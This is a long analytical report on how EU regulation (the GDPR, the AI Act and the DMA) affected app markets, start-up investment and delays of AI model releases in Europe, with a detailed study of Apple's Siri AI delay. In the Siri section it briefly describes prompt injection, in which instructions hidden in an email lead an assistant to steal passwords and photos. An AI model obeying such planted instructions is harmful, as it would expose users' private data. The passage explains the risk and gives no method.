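To value the loss, Janßen and colleagues estimated how readily people substitute one app for another, then simulated removing a random 47% of the apps available before the law. Consumer surplus, meaning what people would have paid for the apps beyond what they did pay, fell 32%, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter. The simulation describes a distant future in which every app from before the law has gone, and it assumes that developers can't predict success at all. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than the 47% fall in all new apps, so developers can probably predict success a little. When Janßen and colleagues allowed for that, the loss fell to 17.5%.

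Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), objected in *Response* that the study had no control group and left out Google's own removal of apps. Daily figures show that the decline began on March 29, 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. That day 116,654 apps disappeared, and half a million had gone by the end of April. The count then held steady until May 19, when it began falling again. A drop that large in one day looks more like a store deleting apps than like thousands of developers giving up at once. Apple's store had no comparable collapse, losing about a tenth of its apps after the law, much as it had before.

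Janßen and colleagues had already acknowledged that they lacked a control group. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They took this as a sign that the law had effects everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same figures.

They did consider Google's removals, but dated them well before or well after the law. Kollnig and Binns reply that a purge of apps without privacy policies, announced in early 2017, must have happened mainly in 2018, because the number of apps did not dip in 2017. This reasoning is circular, because the purge's date is inferred from the drop in apps that the purge is supposed to explain. Neither side had Google's records of which apps it deleted and which ones developers withdrew.

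The claim that the law drove out a third of all apps is therefore the weakest of the main findings. It also matters least to users, since the apps that left around that time had only about 3.3% of the market. Apps that asked for sensitive data left more often than others (29.7% against 15.6% within one quarter), but Google was also targeting some of those apps. Still, the law clearly removed some apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

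The evidence for a fall in new apps is stronger, because quarterly entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. Kollnig and Binns looked at the total number of apps on Apple's store, which can stay fairly stable while fewer new ones arrive. But entry began falling before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues expected this because developers knew the law was coming, but a maturing market could also have caused an early decline. Their estimate of lost consumer surplus attributes the whole fall to the law, so it is too high if anything else contributed.

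None of this shows that Europeans got fewer apps than Americans. Janßen and colleagues confirmed that apps removed from the German version of the store were also removed from versions for countries outside the EU, because the developers or Google had withdrawn them everywhere.

### Investors and European start-ups

Research on investment has a better comparison group, because the GDPR affects American start-ups less than European ones. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare venture deals in the EU and the United States. Its first version covered only the first four months after the law took effect and found that weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6% relative to the United States.

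The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019, and its estimate rose to 26.1% fewer monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was steepest among the ventures the law should affect most, at about 31% for those that rely more on data. It was also larger for companies selling to consumers than for those selling to businesses. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results. The effect was strongest in the first six months.

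These estimates may still be too large, because money can move between the two groups being compared. In an invented example, Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 and the United States 110, so difference-in-differences puts Europe's loss at 20 deals, although it lost only ten. Some investment also moved within Europe. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Academic report*, relayed a finding that investment in European start-ups focused on privacy and security rose by 50%.

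In a newer study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) separated investors by location. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13.2%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0% and the amount invested by 4.5%, but neither fall was statistically significant. Distant investors have more trouble judging whether a start-up complies with an unfamiliar law, which may be why Americans increasingly joined deals led by Europeans. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) puts the fall in American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and notes that it eased over time.

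A revised version under the same title, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a third comparison. It measures how data-heavy industries fared against others in Europe and subtracts the same difference in the United States. A general European slump would hit both kinds of industry and mostly cancel out, which the earlier design could not ensure. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries. If the law also hurt the other industries, the estimate is too small. The data end in 2019, so they can't show whether the loss lasted.

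There is stronger evidence that American investors pulled back from Europe than that European funding collapsed overall. The GDPR also applies to American start-ups with European users, but investors can choose start-ups that don't need European users in their first years, and more of these are in the United States.

### Large suppliers gained ground

Websites rely on other companies for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked these suppliers on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most market share, according to Silicon Continent.

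Websites' use of suppliers returned to its earlier level within months, and regulators did not fine this industry until the end of 2020. The first weeks may therefore show how companies acted when they expected strict enforcement. Johnson warns against attributing the rebound to the law alone, because the industry was growing anyway.

### The benefits that company accounts leave out

Most of the research in Johnson's review finds that the GDPR hurt companies, especially smaller ones and those that depend on data. The findings on innovation are more mixed. In a German survey, 35% of companies complained that data protection rules hampered innovation, while 4.7% reported the opposite. Another study found more patents among IT service companies, but its estimate has a wide margin of error. Frey and Presidente, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), later estimated that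 the law reduced technology companies' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales.

The law's benefits are harder to measure, and some of them appear in these studies as losses. By the law's second year, EU companies using Microsoft's cloud stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. The companies lost a resource, but reducing the amount of personal data they hold is also one of the law's aims.

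The value of that privacy depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Janßen and colleagues put the loss from missing apps at $28.74 per user a year, or roughly $16 if developers can partly predict success. Using other studies, they valued the accompanying drop in apps' requests for sensitive data at between $1.13 and $11.25. But Polish students surveyed before the law took effect said they would pay an average of 6.50 euros a month (78 euros a year) for four of its rights. The two sets of figures cover different things, and people often say they would pay more than they actually would. Still, the choice between them can determine whether the law appears to do more good than harm. Surveys of Norwegian students found no increase in their sense of control over their data after the law.

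When companies lobby, they can cite a figure for their compliance costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that no similar group lobbies for benefits that appear in nobody's accounts.

### Websites that shut Europeans out

Some foreign websites avoided the law by blocking Europeans. On May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, European readers of the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune saw a notice that the site was unavailable in most European countries. Instapaper, an app for saving articles to read later, suspended its European service and restored it in August. The Los Angeles Times eventually reopened to Europeans, but some local American newspapers kept their blocks for years.

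The likely reason is the fixed cost of compliance, which a local newspaper in Missouri could never recover from its few readers in Europe. Google and Facebook also complained about the law, but they had too many European users to leave. Europeans mostly lost services that few of them used.

### How far other governments copied the law

While some websites were closing to Europeans, other governments were passing privacy laws. Johnson cites a count of 162 countries with such laws in early 2023, 42 more than in 2017. Brazil and China are among those that passed laws after the GDPR. California passed its law in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and by June 2023 nine American states had comprehensive privacy laws. Texas and Oregon followed that summer.

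The GDPR can't have caused all of this. If the count is right, 120 countries already had privacy laws in 2017, and the EU's 1995 directive had been available to copy for two decades. Some of the newer laws are also weaker than the GDPR. California's 2018 law let people opt out of the sale of their data, whereas a European company that relies on consent has to get it before using the data.

The EU also gives other governments a reason to copy its privacy law. Companies can send Europeans' data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate, and 14 countries had that status when Johnson wrote, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. In one study, the status was associated with 6 to 14% more digital trade, but the result depends on the United States, which obtained the status for certified companies without passing a national privacy law. The benefit to a country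 that rewrites its law to qualify is therefore less certain.

Companies applied the GDPR's rules outside the EU less than the Brussels effect would predict. Researchers who viewed websites as an American visitor found that EU-based sites with a mainly European audience had cut their suppliers for Americans too, while non-EU sites with few European users had barely changed what Americans received.

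Johnson cites a study that found clinical trials shifted from the EU to countries with weaker data protection after the GDPR. A drug company can recruit patients elsewhere and still sell the drug in Europe, so whether the law applies to a trial depends partly on where the trial is run. An app company that wants European users must follow the GDPR wherever it is based, even if its home country repeals its own privacy law. Governments therefore had little to gain from making consumer privacy rules weaker than the EU's, which helps to explain why privacy laws multiplied even as some investors withdrew.

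Pressure to loosen the GDPR has come largely from within Europe. According to Silicon Continent, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness said that limits on storing and processing data led to high compliance costs and made it harder to assemble data to train AI. Doubts about how the GDPR applies had already delayed some AI models in Europe when the Commission proposed relaxing the law for AI training.

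## How often AI models reach Europe late

The most systematic count of those delays comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In 2026 its researchers compiled 375 releases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

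### What the 68 cases are

GovAI assessed the causes of 68 delays and non-releases. That total appears to combine the EU and the UK, since 11% of the 375 models (about 41) were late in the EU and 7% (about 26) were late in the UK, which adds up to 68 within rounding. A model that was late in both places therefore seems to count twice. If every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, only about 41 different models were late at all.

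GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 late or missing releases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, and left three unexplained. If the researchers judged the causes correctly, regulation was the main reason that between 8% and 11% of the 375 models reached the EU late or not at all. The lower figure, about 29 models, assumes that all 12 releases not attributed to regulation were in the EU. The upper figure assumes that none were, so it includes every late or missing release there.

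Each delay was assigned one primary cause, though there may have been others. For example, a company might be waiting for a regulator's answer while its model also handles Polish badly. The case would get only one label, even if solving that problem alone would not have made the launch any earlier.

The totals also give every case the same weight. A model that arrived two months late counts as much as one that never arrived, and a minor model counts as much as a company's best.

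### Which models came late

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The combined EU rate for the other three must therefore be below the overall 11%. If Meta had made a hypothetical 75 of the 375 releases, it would account for about 20 of the 41 that were delayed or withheld in the EU, and the rate for the other three would be about 7%.

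Models that handle images, audio or live video have had more trouble reaching Europe than text-only models. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its future multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from the EU. Llama 3.1, a text-only family it released that month, was available there, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. One likely reason is that a face or voice can identify a person even without a name, so personal details are harder to remove from pictures and recordings than from text.

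Europeans seldom had to wait for the world's best model. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability, GovAI found that people in the UK never waited for the top-ranked model and people in the EU waited only once. That was in 2024, when Anthropic opened the Claude 3 Opus web app to people in the EU 71 days after Americans got it. EU developers could use the model from the first day through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model. Anthropic may have treated the app and the API differently because it is directly responsible for the personal data of its chat app's users, whereas a business that uses the API takes on much of that responsibility itself.

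Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this is because the companies had turned from research groups into businesses, with legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had gradually explained how data protection law applies to language models. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The 11% figure is an average over eight years and is too high for 2026.

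### Why the GDPR caused more delays than the AI Act

The GDPR applied throughout the 96 months that the study covers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten, and the European Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, which Figueiredo (2026) reported under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But because the duties were so new and not yet enforceable, the finding is a poor guide to what happens once fines are possible.

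People were blaming the AI Act for delays before its first duties applied in February 2025. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reviewed recent delays and the law cited for each: the DMA for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. Companies do prepare for laws in advance, as app developers did for the GDPR, but they can also blame whichever law is in the news.

The GDPR affects language models mainly through training. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people. Asking everyone for consent is impractical, so developers rely on "legitimate interest" instead. Until the end of 2024, no EU-wide body had said whether training a model could qualify.

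The GDPR's other requirements also fit language models badly. Pesch (2025), a law professor, points out in *AI hot mess* that researchers have extracted people's contact details from trained models, so a model can retain personal data that someone has since deleted elsewhere. Pesch is more worried that models invent false statements about the people in their training data, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

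### Meta's pause over training on Europeans' posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead authority in the EU, that it wanted to train its Llama models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. From May 22, it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Fratta (2024) explained in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that Meta would rely on legitimate interest and so would not ask for consent.

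On June 6 the privacy group noyb said it had complained to authorities in 11 EU countries. It objected that Meta's new privacy policy would also allow the use of non-public data, and that people had no effective way to have their data forgotten. The form stopped only future use. Days later Meta said it would use only public content.

On June 14, less than two weeks before the training was due to start, Meta paused it. Fratta, a privacy director at the company, wrote that the DPC had requested the delay on behalf of the EU's data protection authorities. The DPC (2024) welcomed Meta's decision and said it followed "intensive engagement", but nobody had issued a ban. Under the GDPR, a company can wait because a regulator is unhappy, without any formal decision that an outsider could look up.

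Meta also said it could not yet launch its chatbot, Meta AI, in Europe, because without local data the product would be "a second-rate experience". Americans had been using Meta AI since the autumn of 2023.

The DPC wanted the EU's other data protection authorities to help settle the legal question. On September 4, 2024, it asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, for a formal opinion, according to EDRi's *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025). The board normally has eight weeks to reply, but it extended the deadline because the subject was complex and adopted its opinion on December 17.

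The opinion confirmed that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, but it left much open. Bird & Bird's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might". Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (April 2025) claimed that the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The DPC's account (2025) is hard to reconcile with that claim. It described the opinion as general criteria, after which Meta reassessed its plan and the DPC asked for further changes after consulting the other authorities. Meta gave users longer notice and made the objection form work inside its apps and in every European country. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details from the training data and for filtering the model's output.

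A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training anyway. The court refused on May 23, 2025. It accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interest and rejected a claim under the DMA, which forbids the largest platforms to combine a person's data from two of their services without consent. The court reasoned that this ban covers only linking the same person's data across services, and that Meta would not be doing so by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set.

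Training began on May 27, about a year later than planned, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Freshfields found the ruling convincing, but Pesch did not. Pesch thinks the judges gave far too much weight to the DPC's statement, which the DPC published the night before the hearing without citing any provision of the GDPR. Hamburg's data protection authority told the court that it had serious doubts and would start urgent proceedings of its own, but it dropped the plan after the ruling. Pesch was not at the hearing and relies on two people who were, one of them involved on the claimant's side. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another attempt to stop the training, for lack of urgency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*.

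Both cases were emergency proceedings, in which judges make only a quick assessment. The judges let the training go ahead but did not make a final ruling on whether it was lawful. The DPC told Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

### Why the UK was faster under a similar law

Meta paused its British plans at the same time as its EU plans, at the request of the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Three months later, on September 13, 2024, the ICO announced that Meta was resuming. The EU pause lasted eleven and a half months. The company, the plan and the month of the pause were the same, and the UK and EU privacy laws are very similar, so most of the difference probably comes from how the regulators worked.

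Meta had made it simpler for British users to object to the use of their data for AI training and had given them more time to do so. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's announcement on user data to train AI* (2024) says that the ICO "has not provided regulatory approval" for the plan and that Meta must ensure and demonstrate that it complies. Total Telecom's *Meta resumes use of UK user posts to train its AI models* reported that the ICO had confirmed legitimate interest as an acceptable legal basis and that Meta expected an earlier British launch as a result. The two accounts are compatible if the ICO accepted the legal basis in principle but left Meta with the risk of getting the details wrong.

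The ICO could take that position on its own, whereas the DPC had to persuade authorities in other countries. Any of them might disagree, as Hamburg's did even after the board's opinion. *AI at risk in the EU*, an academic article, likewise blames how Europe implements the GDPR more than the law itself.

Enforcement in the EU could also be tougher. X, formerly Twitter, began using its EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok on May 7, 2024, and did not pause as Meta had. The DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court, and in August X agreed to suspend its use of those posts (DPC, 2024). After that, companies had reason to expect a quick response if they launched before resolving regulators' objections.

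British users still waited for some products. OpenAI's video generator Sora, which came out in late 2024, was unavailable in both the UK and the EU in January 2025, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2025).

### How far to trust the causes

This delay is unusually well documented because regulators' own statements confirm that they had concerns about Meta's training plan. But Meta's later actions partly contradict its stated reason for the delay. In June 2024, it said it couldn't launch its chatbot without training on European data. In March 2025, *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the chatbot's launch in 41 European countries, two months before that training began. Meta confirmed that it had not trained the model on EU users' data, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*. That version handled only text, and Meta attributed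 the missing image features to Europe's regulatory environment.

So Meta could have offered a text chatbot in 2024 and decided not to. Legal doubt may still explain the decision, since the board's opinion also covered the use of models trained on personal data, and Meta launched three months after it. A free chatbot also brings in little revenue, so delaying one loses little money. But the think tank CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying products to make a political point. In June 2024 Meta was negotiating with regulators while telling the public that activists wanted to deny Europeans access to AI. Coding the delay as "regulatory" is probably right, but the label covers both companies that had no lawful way to launch and companies that preferred to wait.

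Meta's openness about its plans may have lengthened its delays. According to Fratta, Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. Pesch thinks Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did by announcing its plans and letting people object. The announcement also gave noyb a specific plan to complain about. Some of the gap between Meta's 26% and the other companies' rates could therefore exist because Meta's data use was more visible, not because it was more unlawful.

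The study has no period before the GDPR to compare with, because the law began to apply in May 2018 and the first model release in the study dates from June 2018. The UK offers little contrast because its law is nearly the same. A comparison with Canada or Japan would help. If American companies had also kept 5% of their models from Canadians at first, some of the European delays would look like an ordinary habit of launching at home first.

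GovAI counted models from a limited set of companies, which leaves out much of what Europeans notice. Its data exclude X, Microsoft and Apple, and therefore Siri AI. Apple said in June 2026 that it could not bring Siri AI to iPhones in the EU because of the DMA (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). A product can also be missing while the model behind it is available. Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and expanded them to more than 100 countries while Europeans still saw a plain list of links. A count of models can miss such gaps, so 11% may be too low for AI products in general.

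Press coverage has also overstated the finding. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) introduces it as evidence that EU rules are "stalling AI adoption". GovAI measured when models became available, not how many people used them, and a European who could not use Meta AI in 2024 could use ChatGPT. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, argued more narrowly to Markeviciute that policymakers should count delayed access among the drawbacks when they design AI rules. The rules' benefits, such as an objection form that works in every country, need a separate assessment.

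### Since enforcement of the AI Act began

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, just over two months after the study's data end. By early December there was no prominent report of Meta, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic holding a public model back from the EU because of this power. This is only weak evidence that enforcement doesn't delay models, because four months is a short time and a company that leaves a feature out of its European version may attract no attention.

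Instead of delaying their launches, some developers seem to have stayed on the market without meeting every duty. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many of the published summaries were very hard to locate. If the Commission starts fining companies for missing documents, delaying a launch will become more attractive than it was in the summer of 2026.

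### Restrictions that come from the United States

By 2026 Europeans lacked access to some of the most capable models for reasons unrelated to EU law. Developers had begun to release certain models only to selected organisations, an approach called trusted access. GovAI lists GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos as examples. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to the newsletter AI Central.

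Trusted access creates a gap between the organisations selected for it and everyone else. It is not a delay in the study's sense, because most Americans can't use these models either. A Frankfurt bank that wants a model to search its software for security flaws depends on an American company to select it. If a competitor in New York has already been selected, the competitor can fix its own flaws first. No European law gives the Frankfurt bank a right to access, and complying with the GDPR and the AI Act is not enough to get it.

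The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had for some time received Anthropic's systems before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute regained early access with the next model, Mythos 5.2, and reported on tests of a pre-release version in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

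The most abrupt restriction came from the American government. According to Conner's analysis, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, and they were back on July 1. The department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. The models were Claude Fable, which had been widely available, and the trusted-access version of Mythos.

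The withdrawal lasted 19 days, compared with the 71 days EU users waited for the Claude 3 Opus web app. But people were already using Fable when it was withdrawn, and businesses that had built products on it had to find a replacement at once. By June 29, while both models were still unavailable, GovAI had publicly suggested that American security concerns may now be the greater barrier for Europeans. That suggestion may have looked more persuasive then than it did a week later. Still, European governments can clarify or amend the GDPR when it keeps a model out, but they could not do the same with the Commerce Department's order.

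## Apple's Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt voice assistant, is the best-known AI product missing from Europe at the end of 2026. GovAI's count of 375 models leaves it out because it is a phone feature. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini models and came after more than a year of delays, according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026). Apple introduced it on June 8, 2026, and announced the same day that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones and iPads. Apple blamed the DMA, a competition law.

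### What Apple has to share with rival assistants

The DMA binds "gatekeepers", a small group of companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS, the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. Under the interoperability duty in Article 6(7), when Apple lets its own services use a feature of those systems, it must let competitors use the same feature just as effectively and free of charge. If Apple's headphones connect to an iPhone with one tap, for example, other makers' headphones must be able to do the same. Apple may restrict access where that is strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system's integrity, but it must justify the restriction.

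An assistant needs much more access than headphones do. Siri AI builds an index of the user's messages and other data so that it can answer questions about them, according to the blog post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, which cites an interview with Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, in the French site Numerama. If someone asks when their mother's flight lands, Siri AI can find the flight number in an old message, but a rival's app can't because iOS keeps each app's data separate. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the DMA requires rival assistants to have access to capabilities equivalent to Siri's. So once Siri AI can search messages and act inside other apps, a rival assistant that the user prefers must be able to do so too.

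The duty covers only what Apple gives its own services. If Siri AI is not on the iPhone, Apple has nothing new to share, so it can comply by not launching the assistant.

Apple didn't need permission to launch, either, because the DMA has no approval stage like the one for medicines. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, gatekeepers publish compliance reports and talk frequently with the Commission. Apple could have launched with its own solution and risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

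### The first delay, from 2024 to 2025

Apple had delayed AI features in the EU once before. In June 2024 it said that uncertainty about the DMA would keep Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, off European iPhones that year. According to Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026), Americans got it in late October 2024 and Europeans about five months later, in April 2025.

It is unclear why Apple felt able to launch then, since the text of the DMA had not changed. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German and several other languages, so most Europeans would have had to wait until then anyway for a version in their own language. But language can't explain the whole delay, because iPhone users in Ireland had to wait and those in Britain did not.

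The episode suggests that Apple can cite the DMA as the reason for a delay and later launch under the same law. It is weaker evidence of how long Siri AI will take, because the 2024 features mostly rewrote text, summarised notifications and made pictures, so rivals had less to demand access to.

### The 18-month plan

In June 2026 Apple objected to what it called regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act. Apple wrote in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that it would have to give any assistant direct access to private data as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. That assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user watching. Apple added that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. The danger is real because an attacker can hide instructions in an email that the assistant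 reads, but Apple has to protect Siri AI against the same attack.

In response, Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that rival assistants would ask for data or actions instead of accessing the phone directly. Apple said this would give rivals the same capabilities as Siri AI. But Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that the proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data assistants could access. Access would be unequal if those limits applied only to rivals, but neither side has published enough detail to tell whether they would.

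Apple also wanted to launch Siri AI right away and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the next day that the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). He said Apple had failed to build a compliant solution and had asked for an exemption instead.

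MacRumors, in *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), took this to mean a blanket exemption, which would contradict Apple's account. Regnier's fuller remarks mention an exemption of 18 months, or "at least" 18 months in one transcript. So the "exemption" and Apple's "gradual rollout" are almost certainly the same proposal. Whether Apple offered a firm end date remains in dispute.

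If the 18 months had started when iOS 27 came out on September 14, 2026, they would have ended in March 2028. Siri AI would have had a head start on the iPhone for much of that time, while people were getting used to an assistant. This was the Commission's main objection, which Il Sole 24 Ore summarises as Apple wanting to launch its own assistant before allowing effective competition.

The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI on the iPhone only if rivals can use the same features, so both sides' slogans are true but incomplete. They disagree about whether Apple could open those features safely, and how soon.

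Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer who won't exempt a driver from the speed limit. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, objects that a speed limit is a fixed number, whereas the Commission judges case by case whether a gatekeeper's solution is good enough. The objection is fair, and it matters for the delay because a company can't easily build to a standard it learns only by having its proposals rejected. The Commission can reduce the uncertainty by spelling out the measures in advance, as it was already doing for Google under the same article. In April 2026 it consulted on draft measures to open Android to other companies' AI services, and it expected to make them binding by July 27, according to Bruegel (2026).

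### Why Macs in Europe have Siri AI

Apple still offered Siri AI in the EU on the Mac and Vision Pro headset because they are not subject to the same gatekeeper requirements (Mayo, 2026, *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*). Siri AI is unavailable on the Apple Watch there because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI.

This is unusually good evidence about which law is responsible. A Frenchwoman with a Mac and an iPhone is protected by the same GDPR and the same AI Act on both. By October Siri AI was answering in French on her Mac, as Aymeric reported, and was missing from her phone. So neither data protection law nor a missing French version can be the main obstacle. Britain points the same way, since Apple's announcement covers only the 27 EU members and British data protection law is nearly identical. (China is also waiting for Siri AI, as Chen (2026), in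 *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, reported, but it requires approval before launch.)

The Mac also weakens Apple's safety argument somewhat. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that macOS is a fairly open system, where people run third-party software with wide access to their files. Apple evidently accepts that risk on a computer. It could reply that it has always kept the iPhone more tightly closed, that many more people carry one, and that no law requires it to share the Mac's index with rivals.

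The Mac case doesn't show Apple's motive. A company would withhold the product exactly where the DMA applies whether it honestly feared the law or wanted it changed.

### Withholding a product to change the law

One explanation for the delay is that launching Siri AI without access for rivals would have been unlawful, and launching it with access would have been unsafe until the Trusted System Agent was ready. Another is that Apple held Siri AI back so that disappointed customers would press the Commission to relax the rule.

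The second strategy can be rational even when the product would otherwise be worth launching. In the simple launch calculation, a company waits if the expected penalty is larger than the revenue it loses by waiting. A company that hopes to change the rule has something more to gain:

expected penalty avoided + chance of changing the rule × value of the change > monthly revenue × months of waiting

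Suppose (the figures are invented) that withholding an assistant for a year costs a phone maker 20 million euros a month in lost sales, or 240 million in total, while the expected fine for launching it is 100 million. If the company compares only these two amounts, it launches. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that withholding gets the rule relaxed, and that a relaxed rule is worth 2 billion euros to the company across all its products. This adds 200 million to the expected gain from withholding. Together with the avoided fine, the gain is 300 million, which exceeds the lost sales, so the company holds the assistant back even though the rule will probably not change. Withholding costs even less if the product isn't finished, because there are few sales to lose.

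Siri AI was still in beta in October, even in English, and Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, expected the final version only in spring 2027. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argues that Apple blamed the EU partly because the product wasn't ready and many languages were missing. That can't explain why Siri AI was missing from iPhones in the EU but not from Macs, but it does mean that Apple gave up less by withholding it than it would have with a finished product.

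Apple (2025) also recommended repealing the DMA in its submission to the Commission's review of the law. If the law stayed, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce it instead of the Commission, with input from data protection and cybersecurity agencies. Nine months later, Apple announced the delay in a press release. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the release unusually sharp and more remarkable than the delay itself. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thinks Apple was counting on customers' frustration to sway the Commission, but Apple has not confirmed this, as van Genabith (2026) notes in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*.

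Joswiak denied this, saying that the delay was not an effort to be "punitive" over Apple's feelings about the DMA and that the company had worked hard to avoid it, according to Gadget Hacks. Neither Apple's lobbying nor its loud press release proves otherwise. A company with a genuine complaint about a law would also ask for its repeal, and Apple had to tell European customers somehow that a heavily advertised feature would be missing. The delay has also hurt Apple. In October it announced HomeView, a tablet with a speaker, but not for sale in the EU, which Schwuchow attributes to the missing Siri AI.

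The amount Apple withheld is the hardest fact to reconcile with the innocent explanation. Europeans lost the whole package on their phones, including the writing tools, a Siri mode in the camera and an app for revisiting old conversations. Much of that seems possible without an assistant that can read every message. A reduced Siri AI with less access to the phone would have left Apple with less to share, and mobiFlip points out that Google offers Gemini in the EU without certain extras. This isn't conclusive, because splitting the product would have taken work and rivals could still have demanded equal access to the camera, but a company that only wanted to avoid the dangerous part would probably have tried it.

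The DMA is therefore very probably the reason that Siri AI is missing from European iPhones but present on European Macs. How long it stays missing depends partly on Apple, and there is some support for the view that Apple is using the delay to put pressure on the regulator. The two motives can coexist, because a company with a real compliance problem loses nothing by making its customers angry at the regulator.

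### What would separate the two readings

Apple's written proposals would be the best evidence of whether it was trying to comply. A firm timetable and the same limits on Siri AI as on its rivals would show that it was, while a vague promise to open up later would make the word "exemption" fair. An independent security test of direct access and of the Trusted System Agent could show whether Apple's security concerns justify restrictions under the law's exception.

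In June, Apple reportedly told Numerama that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. Whether it assigned any over the summer is another indication of whether it was preparing to comply or waiting for the rule to change.

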